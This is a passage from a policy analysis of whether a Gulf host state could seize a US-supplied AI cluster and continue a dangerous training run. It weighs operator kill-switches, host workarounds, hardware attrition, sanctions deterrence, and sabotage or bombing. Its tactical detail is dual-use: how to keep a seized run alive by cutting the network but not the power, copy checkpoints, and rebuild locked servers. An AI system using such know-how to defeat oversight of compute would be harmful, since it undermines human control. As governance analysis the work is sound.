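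The Chinese unit also stopped following instructions from Nijmegen. Head office responded in late October by halting wafer shipments to the unit, so each side held half of a production line. China lifted the export block after Presidents Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, and on 19 November the Dutch minister suspended the original order. Both governments had backed down within 50 days, but the court's measures stayed in place and the company remained divided.

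The Chinese unit began looking for other sources of wafers in the last quarter of 2025, and by September 2026 it said it had gradually rebuilt its supply chain and resumed operations at Dongguan. The unit has a stake in the dispute, and it isn't clear how far production had fallen. If its account is right, it took up to 11 months to replace the wafers the legal head office had withheld.

Head office is building a replacement too, by adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and at outside manufacturers. In October 2026 it said it had asked its own subsidiaries for their accounts and received no substantive answer, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026).

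On 11 November 2026, more than 13 months after the first Dutch order, the Amsterdam court told Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia's business and to withdraw two claims from a lawsuit in Dongguan. Wingtech could face fines of up to €300 million, according to the company's own filing, cited in Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China. A Dongguan court has frozen 2.14 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets. The officials the Dutch court appointed to oversee Nexperia acknowledge that Wingtech now controls the Chinese subsidiaries.

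Wingtech owns Nexperia's shares but can't vote them in the Netherlands, and Nexperia owns its Chinese subsidiaries but can't run them. Each side has kept the factories in the country whose courts and officials support it. The dispute has also been expensive for Wingtech, whose shares had lost more than 70% of their value that year by mid-November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

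### Where a cluster differs

The Russian airlines already had pilots and mechanics, and they needed no login from the owners to fly the planes. A host that seized a cluster from an American operator, however, might lack the software, credentials and specialist staff to run it. Iran faced a similar problem in 1951, when it nationalised its British-run oil industry and exports nearly stopped, partly because the British technicians left. *If Compute is the New Oil*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that computing power has no single place to capture, because it depends on several chokepoints, such as chips, software and energy.

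Nexperia may be the closest match for the American companies' share of the Abu Dhabi campus, because its Chinese unit had the building and the workers but needed wafers from the legal owner. If a host took 11 months to replace an American operator's software and staff, even slow sanctions would have time to work. The earlier example allowed 14 days for that replacement, and none of the three cases shows which figure is more realistic. Wafer factories take years to build, but a host might get around a missing password in an afternoon, or might never manage it.

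G42's own share looks more like the Russian fleet. G42 would run its machines itself, so they could keep working much as the planes did. American suppliers could refuse to provide parts, but in Russia the effects of such a refusal took years to show, and a training run would be over long before then.

The Arm China case is harder to classify. Shenzhen could replace Wu's seal because Chinese authorities give a Chinese seal its legal force. Abu Dhabi could just as easily appoint new directors to run a local company, but it couldn't issue new encryption keys for a system that an American operator administers. If the keys were controlled locally, a dispute could end very quickly once the host government changed its mind, as apparently happened in Shenzhen.

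The successful recoveries are also less encouraging for AI than they look. AerCap is a leasing business, so $3.0 billion was a reasonable substitute for its planes. A government trying to stop a dangerous run has no use for compensation three years later. Keeping its own copy of the weights in California wouldn't help either, because the copy in Abu Dhabi would still exist.

Russia held the disputed planes, but its airlines largely stopped flying them outside the country because foreign airports might detain them. A cluster's host might avoid this limit, because the cluster can stay where it is and send its results abroad over a cable. The host could also move some of the hardware, since Brookings notes that Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips are portable enough to smuggle, though the much larger Cerebras WSE-3 is harder to steal.

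### The strikes of 1 March 2026

Possession of a cluster is less secure when someone outside the dispute can attack it with drones. On 1 March 2026, Iran responded to the American military operation against it with drone strikes that damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Brookings reports that Amazon confirmed structural damage and interrupted power, and that water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. Iranian state media claimed that Iran targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

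Amazon had the legal rights and the logins, and the host states had the police and the armies. Iran had no rights, logins or forces on site, but it could still deprive both of machines within hours. It couldn't use those machines afterwards. A drone can only stop a training run, whereas a host that seized the cluster could also continue it.

Brookings points out that an attacker can take a large cluster offline without hitting the chips, by disabling the cooling, transformers or generators. Underground buildings and air defences help, but they are expensive and may not withstand a long campaign by cheap drones. The host can't guarantee safety by contract either, because the attacker isn't a party to the contract. A 2019 attack on two Saudi oil processing plants gave some warning of this risk. It disrupted nearly half of the country's oil production, as CSIS recalled shortly before the war.

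Network cables are vulnerable too. In 2024, damage to four cables under the Red Sea disrupted about a quarter of internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East. Yemen's Houthis have been accused of cutting them but deny it, according to CSIS. If similar damage cut off a Gulf cluster, the machines could keep running while an American operator lost remote access. The people in the building would then have more control, whether or not they had planned to take it.

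## Who could stop the machines, or keep them running, after a seizure?

A host government that sends police into a data centre gets the building straight away, but it gets a working cluster only if the software is still usable. An American operator could lock the software from abroad if it acted first. To keep using the cluster, the host would need people who can keep a large training run going and, eventually, spare parts.

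### The first hours

While relations are normal, the operator's engineers are logged in to the management software, some on site and others abroad. They can end every job and cancel everyone else's logins within minutes. Deleting encryption keys would do more lasting damage. On a well-protected cluster, the disks hold only encrypted data, and each server fetches a key when it starts and keeps it in memory while it runs. If the operator deletes the stored keys and shuts the servers down, nobody can read the checkpoints, however long they keep the disks.

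The host can act just as quickly with cruder tools, by cutting the network link or the power. Cutting the outside link locks out the engineers abroad, but the servers can still exchange data with one another, so a training run may carry on with its storage unlocked. Cutting the power stops the run and clears the keys from memory, so a host could accidentally lock itself out of the disks. A host that wants to keep a run going should therefore cut the link and protect the power supply.

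With an hour's warning, the operator can stop the jobs, delete the keys and send its staff home, leaving the host with expensive machines to set up from scratch. If the seizure comes without warning, the operator's engineers in California might see only that the connection had dropped, which a broken cable could also cause. By the time they learned that soldiers were in the building, they would be unable to connect to the machines.

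An operator can prepare for this by making the machines lock themselves after a period without contact. A one-hour limit would halt the cluster whenever a cable fault lasted longer than that, while a 24-hour limit would give the host a day to copy whatever is on the unlocked disks. A full checkpoint takes only about three hours to copy at the network speed assumed earlier. Chips could also be built to stop working unless they kept receiving permission from abroad. This could shorten the first stage because reinstalling the software wouldn't remove the feature, but it would involve the same trade-off over cable faults.

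The outcome also depends on who works at the site. A local engineer with a full administrator account can keep the run going and unlock what the operator has locked, and the host's police can order that engineer to help. Russian airline managers faced this kind of pressure in 2022. The operator could require a second approval from abroad for important commands, but then its own staff could not make some repairs whenever the link failed.

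Khazna, which is building the Abu Dhabi campus, told Khaleej Times that it operates 30 data centres. The host country therefore already has staff who can maintain the cooling and electricity, even if only Americans knew how to run the computing jobs.

### The promise of American operators

When American officials announced the campus in May 2025, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick addressed worries about control by saying, "In the UAE, American companies will operate the data centres," according to The National's *UAE-US AI campus announced as Trump visits Abu Dhabi* (2025). He also wrote on X that Washington would authorise advanced data centres abroad only if they worked with US-approved operators and cloud companies. The National's *Trump AI diplomacy* gives his examples as Google, Microsoft, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud division. The two governments would jointly regulate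 access to the computing power, according to TechRepublic's *In ‘Major Milestone,’ US and UAE Team Up*.

This is a serious reply to the timing argument, because an American operator could stop a job within minutes of deciding to. But it works best with warning, and the officials were mostly addressing a different fear, that the chips would end up in China. David Sacks thought a security agreement and a "trust but verify" approach would easily deal with that, noting that AI hardware is too big to smuggle in a briefcase like diamonds. He proposed counting the racks, but a count wouldn't reveal a seizure, because the chips would still be in place.

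The July 2026 export rule also requires less than Lutnick's statement implied. It approves recipients and users but does not require an American operator. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) confirms that the approved list includes the Emirati government. A ministry could therefore buy a cluster and run it entirely with its own staff.

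The published terms give little detail on inspection. According to the rule in the Federal Register, BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, but the rule sets no schedule for visiting data centres. It also doesn't specify who may log in to the machines from where, or give anyone outside the country a right to stop a job. It has no special penalty for a host that takes over a site, though BIS can withdraw its approvals and the ordinary penalties for breaking export law still apply. In 2025 Just Security listed inspection, remote access and penalties among the things nobody outside the talks knew about, and more than a year later the public still knows little about them.

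The conditions on G42's chips are private, though the US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* says BIS will monitor compliance "on an ongoing basis". Those conditions, or the American companies' contracts, could include a remote shutdown, but it would be unwise to assume they do.

In February 2026, G42 announced a voluntary scheme to track how its own share of the American chips is used. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress that the scheme could give American policymakers "total transparency" about improper access (Combs (2026), in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). The UAE Embassy says in *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* that cryptography tracks every workload on the cluster in real time. The scheme is still a pilot, and both Helberg and the embassy have reasons to praise it.

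If the tracking works, US officials might notice a suspiciously large job on the day it starts. They would certainly notice if the data stopped arriving. That could speed up detection by days, but neither description includes a way for an outsider to stop the job, and G42's machines have no American operator who could stop it.

This could change if G42 becomes a "U.S. company" to keep its approval. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) raises the possibility of putting the sensitive parts of the business under a separate board controlled by Americans. That would help in the first hours after a seizure only if the American managers also controlled the administrator accounts and encryption keys. Washington could ask for that control whether or not G42 becomes a U.S. company.

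The American companies' share may not be entirely separate from G42 either. Just Security suggested that G42 might own the whole cluster and rent most of it to American companies, and it was unclear whether G42 would help manage chips that weren't its own. If G42's engineers have administrator accounts on the rented machines, G42 could have more control over the American companies' 80% in a crisis than the agreement suggests, closer to the control it has over its own 20%.

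### Data embassies

One proposal is to use data embassies to bring the machines under American law without moving them. A data embassy is a data centre whose contents are subject to another country's law, somewhat like the files in a diplomatic mission. CSIS describes Emirati and Saudi proposals for "digital embassies", in which foreign governments and companies would control their data and systems under their own national laws. Just Security wrote in 2025 that it was unclear whether American officials had adopted anything similar, or whether local partners would accept it. The July 2026 rule doesn't provide for data embassies.

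Under a treaty signed in 2017, Estonia keeps copies of important government databases at a site in Luxembourg that Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's permission. The arrangement makes sense partly because Estonia would still have the originals if Luxembourg broke the treaty. A frontier cluster in Abu Dhabi has no duplicate unless someone pays for one.

Legal immunity also depends on the host continuing to respect it. When a crowd took over the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979, the staff shredded only some of their files, and Iranians later pieced many of the shreds back together. The International Court of Justice ruled for the United States in May 1980, but Iran did not release the last hostages until January 1981.

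A data embassy could still give the United States some time if its treaty covered guards and system access as well as jurisdiction. American guards might delay local police long enough for engineers to delete the keys, and the treaty could reserve the administrator accounts for Americans. Without such provisions, a data embassy mainly strengthens the legal case against the host afterwards. The United States had a strong legal case after its embassy in Tehran was seized, but it did not get the embassy back.

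### Getting a locked cluster to work

If the operator locks the machines and leaves, the host can still attach equipment directly and replace the disks. This means it can usually regain administrator access to an ordinary server by wiping it and installing new software. Doing this to more than ten thousand servers takes organisation, but much of the software is free to download. If the old training data and checkpoints are encrypted and the keys are gone, however, the host has to find its own data and a model to train.

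Abu Dhabi would have some experience and existing models to build on. Its Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon 180B, released in 2023, on up to 4,096 chips, and anyone can download other companies' open-weight models and train them further. Finding engineers who can make an enormous cluster work efficiently is harder.

*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by the cluster-management software company Lablup, shows how much help even a small cluster can need. It describes a Korean cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 chips in the second half of 2025. When the engineers expanded a job from 16 servers to 60, throughput fell by 22% until they retuned it. Loading the data initially took more than eight hours. They also hit a storage bottleneck that had not appeared in tests on two to four servers. Lablup thinks none of the five organisations working on the cluster, which included Nvidia's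 Korean arm and the storage supplier, could have found the cause alone.

A seized cluster might have 100,000 chips and no suppliers willing to help run it. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how hard training is at that size, even for Meta. In the usual method, all the chips must work at the same time, so one failure stops the whole job. The researchers expect a failure every 18 minutes, and restarting takes up to 10 minutes. That can leave as little as 8 minutes of useful work in every 18, or 44%.

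Meta wrote software that lets most of the cluster continue while the broken part restarts, which raised useful time to 80%. A host without such software would get 45% less output from identical hardware than Meta's engineers would. The method is now public, so a good team could try to reproduce it, but might not succeed within a short crisis.

The host could also use fewer chips. When Meta used the usual method on about 32,000 chips, they did useful work 95 to 97% of the time, equivalent to around 31,000 chips that never fail. Without Meta's software, the full 100,000 would do useful work 44% of the time, equivalent to 44,000. That is about two-fifths more work from about three times as many chips. The host might sensibly start with the smaller job, which its engineers would have a better chance of running.

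A host that seizes a run without stopping it avoids most of this setup but still has to keep the run going. Software can handle many failures automatically, but in Lablup's data only 4 of 12 sequences of automatic retries got a failed job running again. Manual restarts worked even less often, 12.5% of the time. These are small numbers from one young cluster, but they suggest that without skilled staff, a very large run could stop on its first day.

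Some faults also require people who know the particular system. At Meta, servers that produced wrong numbers caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced them all to seven machines, in investigations that took from hours to several days. In one case, the error was in 32 consecutive weights out of two trillion. A team new to the system might not notice such an error until it had spoiled the model.

Running copies of a finished model is much easier than training one. A model with a trillion weights fits in the memory of two B200 servers, and each copy works independently of the others. Each copy would stop about once every seven months at the rate Meta reports for its 32,000-chip job, which is 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. Earlier sections assumed that a host would need 14 days to get a seized cluster working. That seems reasonable, perhaps even longer than necessary, for running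 copies of a model whose weights the host can read, but it seems optimistic for a 100,000-chip training run with a new team.

### Losing machines without replacing them

Large clusters break down constantly, but that does not necessarily mean a seized one would soon stop without American support. Figures published in 2024 for Meta's Llama 3 run work out to 3.8 unplanned interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, assuming eight chips to a server and all of them in use. Meta's newer figure is lower, at 2.3. Lablup's 63-server cluster had 17 failures in 55 days, or 4.9 a day per 1,000 servers, though the companies may not count failures in the same way.

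Dead chips rarely cause interruptions. Lablup matched ten of its failures to error codes from the chips' driver, and the recommended response to each was to restart the program, reset the chip or reboot the server. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google repairs its AI machines. Each machine has more than 100 replaceable parts, and taking a part out and plugging it back in fixes many faults. If the machine keeps failing its tests, which take many hours, it goes to an expert technician. A host could do the simple repairs immediately but might get stuck on the hard ones.

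There is less evidence on how many machines fail permanently. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month in IBM's AI clusters, where many failures needed repair by the manufacturer. An older figure comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. Its 18,688 graphics chips lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing, which *GATE* (2025) converts to a failure rate of about 0.3 a year, or 2.5% a month. Some of Titan's chips failed much earlier than expected, so this figure might overstate the rate for better chips.

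The table's example is a cluster of 100,000 chips in 12,500 servers. The first two rows use IBM's figures as the share of servers that fail permanently each month, which overstates permanent losses because some servers could be repaired. The other two show what happens if technicians can reuse parts from broken servers.

| Permanent failures | Chips working after 1 month | After 6 months | After 12 months |
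|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of servers a month, no repairs | 98,000 | 88,600 | 78,500 |
| 5% a month, no repairs | 95,000 | 73,500 | 54,000 |
| 5% a month, half repaired with salvaged parts | 97,200 | 84,300 | 71,000 |
| 5% a month, all repaired with salvaged parts | 99,400 | 96,300 | 92,800 |

Salvage helps because a server with one broken chip still contains seven good ones. If eight servers each have one bad chip, technicians can take one server apart and use its good chips to repair the other seven. They lose one server instead of eight, so the cluster shrinks an eighth as fast. Salvage helps less when the broken part is one that each server has only one of, because two servers with the same failure can't supply each other with a replacement.

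Actual repairs would fall somewhere between the second and fourth rows. Some designs fix the chips to a shared board, so a technician without the manufacturer's tools has to replace the whole board. Even in the 5% row without repairs, more than half the chips still work after a year. That 46% loss is about the same as the 45% the host might lose on the first day without Meta's software.

The host can also leave some machines switched off as a reserve, like Huawei's stockpile. Suppose it trains on 60,000 chips and keeps 40,000 idle. If 5% of the running servers fail each month, the host loses 3,000 chips' worth a month and can replace them from the reserve for about 13 months, assuming machines don't fail while switched off. If all 100,000 chips ran from the start, the cluster would fall to 60,000 in about 10 months.

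Operators keep some reserve in normal times too. Lablup's cluster had 3 spare servers out of 63. Cui (2025) projected in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* that larger systems would need 5 to 20% extra capacity to cover failures. If 5% of machines failed permanently each month, such a reserve would keep a job at full size for one to four months.

Failures also tend to concentrate in a few machines. The same three servers accounted for more than half of the times Lablup's operators excluded a server from a job. Not every exclusion was due to a hardware failure, since operators excluded some servers as a precaution or because they were slow. Still, a host could leave out the worst machines early and might find the rest more reliable than the average for the whole cluster.

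The network should last longer than the servers. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that at the Chinese company Alibaba, 0.051% of the switches connecting racks of servers had a critical error or crash each month, or about 0.6% a year. Each switch serves many machines, so a switch failure does more damage than a server failure, but a few spares would help a lot.

A fault in firmware, the basic software built into a device, would be more dangerous because it can affect thousands of identical parts. Salpekar and colleagues describe one that made solid-state drives stop accepting new data. Salvaged drives would have the same fault, so the host would have to get a fix from the manufacturer or write its own, which is usually much harder. Such a failure might happen in the first week or never, so Washington couldn't rely on it to stop a run.

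Damage to the building is also hard to predict. Six months after drones hit Amazon's data centres in the UAE, services there were still disrupted (Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*), even though Amazon could legally buy whatever it needed. A host that damaged the cooling or transformers during a seizure might wait longer for replacements than for any chip. At the Abu Dhabi campus, the host would have some stock. Khazna said it had stored hundreds of pieces of equipment there before the war disrupted deliveries, but it may have installed much of that since.

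### Ten days, then ninety

The loss of parts is far too slow to matter in a ten-day crisis. If 5% of chips fail each month and none are repaired, about 98,300 of 100,000 chips still work on day 10. The effect on a longer run is noticeable but small. A run that would take 90 days on a fully supported cluster would take about 98 days without repairs, if its speed depends only on the number of working chips.

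This doesn't depend much on the failure rate. As an extreme case, suppose that a failure occurs every 18 minutes and each one permanently destroys an eight-chip server. Around 94,000 chips would still be working on day 10. The 90-day run would take about 134 days. The delay might give slow sanctions time to work, but it would not stop the run by itself.

If the operator locks the machines before it loses access, the host needs new software, readable data and a team that can run the cluster. Even if this takes only the assumed 14 days, the host would miss the ten-day deadline. That might be enough to stop a dangerous run without sanctions, as long as the host hadn't already copied the checkpoint. If the host gets into the control room first and finds local staff with the right accounts, this protection may disappear within an hour.

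G42's own share doesn't have this protection unless private terms provide it. Suppose G42 is ten days from finishing training a dangerous model when every American supplier ends its support, and the host refuses to stop the training. If G42's engineers can keep the job running, it finishes about two hours late, even at the 5% failure rate.

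## Can the threat of slow punishment prevent a fast seizure?

The examples so far began after a host had decided to seize a cluster or refuse to stop a run. But a host can weigh the consequences before it decides. If it expects sanctions to ruin its AI industry over the following year, it may leave the cluster alone. The threat of sanctions has then prevented the crisis, so the sanctions don't have to take effect by any deadline.

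This is deterrence by punishment. It should work when

chance of punishment × cost of punishment > gain from the seizure

with all three as the host estimates them. The delay before the punishment hurts makes surprisingly little difference. A government that discounts future losses by 10% a year would treat a $100 billion loss in 60 days' time as about $98 billion today, and the same loss in a year's time as about $91 billion.

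In the table, which uses invented numbers, the full punishment would cost the host $100 billion. The chance that the United States follows through varies by column.

| Host's gain from seizure | 90% chance (expected cost $90 billion) | 50% chance ($50 billion) | 20% chance ($20 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | deterred | deterred | deterred |
| $40 billion | deterred | deterred | seizes |
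| $80 billion | deterred | seizes | seizes |
| $200 billion | seizes | seizes | seizes |

In the last row, even guaranteed punishment would fail to deter the host, because it costs only half of what the host gains. But the table assumes that the seizure works. If the operator can lock the machines, the host might have only a 25% chance of getting a useful cluster. Its expected gain then falls from $200 billion to $50 billion, and a 90% chance of punishment is enough to deter it, as long as Washington would also punish a failed attempt. Technical locks that work quickly therefore make slow sanctions more effective, though neither would deter this host alone.

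### What the host would lose

Defenders of the Gulf deals, including Patel and colleagues and Lawfare, use similar reasoning when they count the region's dependence on American technology as an advantage. But Lawfare warns that without follow-through, the United States would give away its leverage.

Losing future chips would be a large penalty in the early years. Under the preliminary import agreement, a host that seized the first 200 MW would give up five times as many chips every year. But if the campus ever reached 5 GW, the host would be seizing five years' worth of imports. The threat to withhold the next shipment weakens as the site fills up, though more slowly if new chips quickly make the old ones obsolete.

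Some evidence suggests that Gulf companies respond to this kind of pressure before anyone punishes them. According to the Asia Society, G42 agreed, at the White House's demand, to phase out Huawei's hardware and sell its stake in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as part of its deal with Microsoft. Saudi Arabia's Humain pledged not to buy from Huawei. But Lawfare notes that control of the Chinese investments G42 gave up passed to another fund controlled by the same Emirati national security adviser. The pressure changed G42's behaviour, though perhaps less than Washington hoped, and selling some shares is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a decisive AI system.

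The UAE also has a lot of property that the United States could freeze as quickly as it froze Russia's reserves. Patel and colleagues mention a G42 data centre in Fort Worth, Texas, and the Emirati state fund Mubadala's 82% stake in the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries. The UAE also relies on American protection against Iran, and losing that protection could be worse than losing chips.

### A host that expects to outgrow the punishment

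The condition assumes that the year after a seizure would be ordinary, but a host might believe that the AI it was about to build would make later punishment irrelevant.

In the earlier example of a seizure for training, sanctions took effect on day 65 and the new model was ready on day 74. Suppose the $100 billion punishment is spread evenly over two years. If the host were sure the model would free it from sanctions, it would expect to face them for nine days, at a cost of about $1.2 billion. The delay in punishment would then reduce the threat by nearly 99%, compared with 2% under ordinary discounting.

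Even partial confidence in escaping the sanctions weakens the threat. If the host sees a 60% chance of escaping them, the expected cost of a 90% chance of punishment falls from $90 billion to about $36 billion. A $40 billion gain is then enough to make the seizure look worthwhile, even if the host is wrong about the technology.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, argue that a state with sole access to artificial superintelligence (ASI) could invent weapons faster than anyone else and perhaps even overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. ASI means AI far better than humans at nearly all mental work. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that any state would get so far ahead. They argue that progress may not come in a sudden jump, rivals may steal the leading model, and states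 could protect their nuclear forces well enough to keep them usable.

Those doubts seem stronger for a Gulf host than for China, the rival Wildeford and Delaney mainly discuss. The UAE would be trying to overtake the United States, a nuclear power whose companies had more chips and probably better models. But it wouldn't have to succeed to escape punishment. It might only need a new weapon frightening enough to make Washington hesitate, and developing one could take much less computing power than overtaking the United States.

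In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) look for ways to make the United States resilient enough that it need not race to build AGI first. They are concerned with geopolitical rivals, but resilience would also help to deter a host from seizing a cluster. The better the United States could withstand a hostile state's new AI, the less reason a host would have to expect that seizing one would let it escape punishment.

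### When nobody planned a seizure

A host might refuse to stop a run because it thinks the run is safe. It compares the threatened punishment with the cost of pausing, which may be small. If a $30 billion cluster has a useful life of five years, two weeks of idle time costs about $230 million. Even a 1% chance of the $100 billion punishment has an expected cost of $1 billion, so the host should agree to pause while its experts look at the evidence. On these numbers, a refusal is much easier to deter than a seizure.

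This works only if the host trusts that the pause will end. If it suspects that Washington will demand that the model be deleted, or keep extending the pause while American companies catch up, agreeing might mean losing the whole project. A fixed end date would help. Making the threat in advance would also help, because officials would otherwise spend part of a ten-day crisis devising a penalty.

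Honest disagreement also makes punishment less likely. American officials might be willing to wreck relations with a partner that had seized a cluster, but not with one that had asked for better evidence, especially if American scientists also disagreed.

An accident is harder to deter because nobody chooses it. The prospect of a penalty might have made OpenAI's staff take the warning signs of 2026 more seriously, but it also gives an operator or host a reason to hide an accident. Hiding it would delay detection, which was already the slowest stage in those incidents. American aviation regulators handle a similar problem by waiving most penalties for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation.

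### What Washington would lose

The chance that the United States would follow through also depends on how much the punishment would hurt it. Brookings warns that if much of the American AI industry depends on foreign sites, the host states could gain "structural leverage" over American decisions, and that moving the computing elsewhere would be expensive. It compares this, with some reservations, to the world's dependence on chip factories in Taiwan. It also suggests that such concentration could lead the United States to commit further to defending the sites. Washington might then be protecting a host's clusters while threatening to punish the host.

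Suppose that punishing the host would cost the United States $30 billion, and that Washington would pay up to $50 billion to show that seizures have consequences. Washington would then carry out its threat. If American companies later moved so much work to the site that punishment would cost $70 billion, Washington would not carry it out, and the host could work that out. The threat would no longer be believable, even though the host would need American chips as much as before.

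Freezing some of the property within Washington's reach would create this problem. GlobalFoundries supplies chips to the Pentagon, for example, and Patel and colleagues expect Gulf money to lower the cost of building data centres in the United States. Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, says in Arab News' *Oil to algorithms* that both sides have leverage. The United States could limit licences, while the Gulf states could freeze payments, return to Chinese suppliers, or "even try to seize control of the chips".

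The host also has military leverage. According to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026), BIS justified the July rule partly by the UAE's support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The US would find it awkward to punish the UAE during the same war, having just rewarded it for its help.

The administration's resolve is also in doubt. Just Security reports that the UAE's national security adviser bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. It isn't clear how much this influenced chip policy, but deterrence depends on what the host expects, and Emirati leaders might reasonably expect leniency. They could also remember that Trump began to reverse the ZTE ban after 28 days. Just Security adds that a change of leadership in Washington could undo the July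 rule, so a host that feared the next administration might prefer to seize the cluster before it took office.

Officials are more likely to follow through on a threat to remove a benefit if the benefit ends unless they renew it, as with G42's temporary approval to receive chips. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) notes that BIS would consider a company's compliance record when deciding on a new application. A refusal to pause a run could therefore count against G42 without a new sanctions campaign. The approval for Emirati government agencies has no expiry date, so officials would have to decide to withdraw it.

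### Sabotage

If the threat of punishment fails, the United States could still use force. The best-known proposal comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Hendrycks published in March 2025 with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expected that a state that saw a rival about to gain overwhelming power through AI would threaten to sabotage the rival's project. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD).

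The sabotage could begin with covert operations that spoil a training run and escalate to physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja emphasise that a state would attack the project before it succeeded rather than retaliate afterwards, so the threat works even if nobody can prove who carried out the attack. They want governments to agree in advance on which activities would provoke sabotage, signal how they would escalate, and set up inspections. Their clearest red line is a large number of AIs designing the next generation of AI without human researchers.

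Several objections concern whether a government could act in time. David Abecassis argued that once research is fully automated, it might produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections are for months to years, and that inspections could support earlier red lines. Their reply is reasonable for an industry-wide acceleration, but less helpful for a single run whose danger becomes apparent ten days before it finishes. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that rivals could see each other's progress well enough to judge when to attack.

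In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone, because a state that ignores it and is sabotaged loses only the AI project it would have lost by giving in. If sabotage has an 80% chance of success and does no other harm, a host seeking a $200 billion gain still expects $40 billion from going ahead. Adding a 50% chance of the $100 billion punishment would be enough to deter it, so the objection is weaker when sabotage is combined with sanctions. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that defending a project against sabotage would use up resources, and that a state that ignored repeated warnings would reveal its intentions.

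Much of the remaining criticism concerns two nuclear powers. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr says the basic threat "just isn't credible" between the United States and China. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, which might deter China from attempting one. According to *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, mutual sabotage encourages miscalculation because it has no Nash equilibrium (a situation in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy).

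These objections matter less for a Gulf host, which has no nuclear weapons and couldn't sabotage American AI on a comparable scale. Washington also knows where the campus is and roughly how many chips it has sold there, though it may still not know what the chips are computing.

Sabotage also takes preparation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that large training runs could be relatively easy to sabotage, but governments might not develop the methods in time. Stuxnet, the computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, took years of work before it damaged roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. An attack on a cluster would also need access to its systems, preferably before the crisis began.

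A saboteur could damage the model without stopping the machines by introducing small errors into the weights, like the ones Meta's engineers had to trace. But the attacker couldn't easily check whether the model had become useless, or whether the host had gone back to a clean checkpoint. If the deadline were near, Washington might not trust an attack whose results it couldn't see.

### Bombing a partner's data centre

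According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of ballistic attack alone, "a dangerously unstable situation". The UAE plans underground sites and stronger air defences in response to Iran, but these would also make an American attack harder.

Missiles could stop a training run at the present campus within minutes by hitting the power and cooling equipment. The checkpoints would probably survive on their drives, so the host could move them to another cluster. If Washington gave several hours' warning so that workers could leave, the host would also have time to copy a full checkpoint out of the building. Without a warning, the attack might kill engineers, including Americans. Once the UAE had divided its computing among several sites, the United States might have to hit all of them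 to be sure of stopping the run.

The United States has the aircraft and missiles to do this. But it has forces at Al Dhafra air base, near Abu Dhabi, and the UAE could block flights from the base or surround it. American planners would therefore want to attack from ships or other countries, after moving their own people out of danger. Moving them would take time and might reveal the plan. The attackers might also face the UAE's American-made Patriot and THAAD missile defences.

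The destroyed equipment might be the smallest loss. If the 1 GW first phase costs $30 billion, the first 200 MW would account for about $6 billion, much of it for American companies' use. The United States could also lose its bases in the UAE and any Emirati help in finding copied checkpoints. Saudi Arabia and other partners would learn that hosting American AI could make them American targets.

The nearest precedent is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in June 1981. The United States joined the rest of the UN Security Council in condemning the attack and temporarily held back fighter jets that Israel had ordered. Iraq lost the reactor but then expanded a secret nuclear weapons programme. The bombing took about two minutes, but Israel's cabinet had approved it more than seven months earlier, and the target was in an enemy country. In a ten-day crisis, an American president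 would have less than a week to decide whether to bomb a country where American troops were stationed.

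## Would a cluster on American soil be stopped any faster?

Warnings about foreign clusters depend on a comparison, usually unstated, with a cluster in Texas or Virginia that the American government could shut down in time. As far as the public record shows, the government has never ordered a company to halt a training run. The closest case is a June 2026 order against two finished models. Users lost access within hours, but the law behind that order is poorly suited to halting a domestic training run.

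### The order against Fable 5

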